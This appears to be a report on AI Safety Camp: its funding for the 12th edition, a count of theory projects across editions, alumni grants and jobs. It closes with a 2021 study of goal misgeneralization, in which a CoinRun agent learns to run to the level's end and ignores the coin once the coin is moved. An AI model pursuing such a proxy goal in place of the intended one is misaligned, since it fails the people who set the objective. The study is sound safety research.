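AI Safety Camp put the basic cost of the 12th edition, in 2027, at $126,000. With $180,000 it could also plan further ahead and try to hire another organiser. A matching fund still had $90,000 available until 31 March 2026, so donors would have to give $63,000 to cover the basic cost or $90,000 to reach $180,000.

*12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen's funding proposal on Manifund, set a minimum of $20,000 and a deadline of 6 March. With 41 days left, nobody had pledged anything. At least one participant in the 11th edition contributed later, but the organisers do not appear to have published a final total. They are going ahead with the 12th edition, so they must have found enough money to start.

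### How much theory, and who came back

The organisers list what teams produced but do not mark which projects were theory. The count below includes projects whose main product or stated aim was a definition, argument or theorem about how AI systems learn, choose, pursue goals or stay under control. It excludes policy work, surveys, studies of human values and projects that mainly produced software or experiments.

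| Edition | Teams | Theory projects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Newcomblike learning |
| 2 | 10 | Limiting optimisation through diminishing returns |
| 3 | 9 | Wireheading |
| 4 | 6 | Goal-directedness |
| 5 | 12 | None |
| 6 | 13 | Modularity |
| 7 | 3 | Uncontrollability of AGI |
| 8 | 16 | Soft optimisation; uncontrollability of AGI |
| 9 | 29 | SatisfIA; agent structure |
| 10 | 31 | Trust; factored spaces; pattern learning; hashiness |
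| 11 (planned) | 27 | Agents that increase human power; AI's lack of integrity; AI that changes its own design; assumptions behind AI doom |

That makes 14 theory projects among about 134 teams in the first ten editions, or roughly one in ten. The share was about the same in the first five editions as in the next five. Counting work on human values and projects that mixed theory with experiment would more than double the total, adding projects such as Benjamin Kolb's tests of soft optimisation, the Autostructures project and a 2019 paper on detecting corrupted rewards.

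The early counts are probably too low. The organisers' list of outputs depends on people adding their work, so it can omit teams that never finished anything. For example, a first-edition team on bounded rationality (how agents reason with limited resources) received a $30,000 grant but has no entry. For the 10th edition, AI Safety Camp summarised projects whether or not they had results. Johannes Mayer's pattern-learning team reported only that it was making progress on modelling simple, open-ended environments.

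Even the number of teams is uncertain. The organisers' statistics list 12 teams for the 5th edition, but AI Safety Camp described six, with 23 members in total, in its report that summer. For the 8th edition, the statistics list 16 teams and AI Safety Camp gives 14.

About 50 people worked on the theory projects in the first ten editions. Six people appear on theory projects in two editions: Kolb, Simon Fischer, Heitzig, Demski, Forrest Landry and Ellen. Demski's second appearance is inferred from *AI Safety Camp 11*, which names one co-lead of the integrity project only as Abram.

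Only Kolb and Fischer were newcomers who joined one theory team and then another. The organisers list both on SatisfIA in 2024, so Kolb took part in all three soft-optimisation projects from 2023 to 2025. The other four already had their own lines of research. Heitzig returned in 2026 with an agent that would "softly" maximise people's long-term power to pursue whatever goals they might have, whereas SatisfIA had avoided maximising anything.

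These numbers are a poor measure of who stayed engaged. They don't reflect that Altair's research group took up his project or that Demski's students kept meeting him after the camp. They also leave out people who moved between theory and experiments. Roland Pihlakas worked on the 2018 project about diminishing returns, joined a team on balancing several objectives in 2021 and led one on conflicting human values in 2025. The three projects address closely related questions, but only one meets the counting rule.

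By the end of 2024, camp teams had raised about $1.4 million in grants to continue their work. About a third of it went to theory, and most of that, $305,000, was for the uncontrollability project. The modularity team received $125,000 and the bounded-rationality team $30,000. One policy team from the 8th edition raised $594,000, more than all the theory teams together.

The organisers also listed 43 jobs that alumni had taken in AI safety. One was at OpenAI, though the organisers considered any position there harmful on balance. The only entry for MIRI, the long-standing centre for agent foundations, was an internship.

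### An experiment from 2021

The 5th edition had no theory project by this count, but an empirical team produced one of the camp's best-known papers, "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning". Jack Koch, James Le and Jacob Pfau, with Lauro Langosco as an outside collaborator, studied agents that remain competent in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal.

One of their tests used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent that learned to collect coins and one that learned to run to the end would earn the same reward. The team then moved the coin to random places. The agent could still get through the level, but it ignored the coin and ran to the end.

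The previous year's goal-directedness team had tried to define what it means for any system to have a goal. Koch and his colleagues needed only two possible goals that led to the same behaviour in training and different behaviour in a test. They could tell that the agent was not going after the coin without settling exactly what its goal was, which might have been "reach the end" or "keep moving right".

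This made progress much easier to recognise. By the end of June 2021, weeks after the camp, the team had a paper accepted for a workshop at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. The conference itself published a version in 2022. The Newcomblike team, which had met in person, took much longer to publish a conference paper.

Langosco became the paper's first author, and Lee Sharkey, from another team in the same edition, also joined. The project was empirical, but the researchers also had to do some conceptual work, writing a separate post on terminology and renaming the problem from "objective robustness failure" to "goal misgeneralization". The project also differed in that they had an existing set of games to modify and could see within one run whether the agent went for the coin. The online format did not hinder a project like that.
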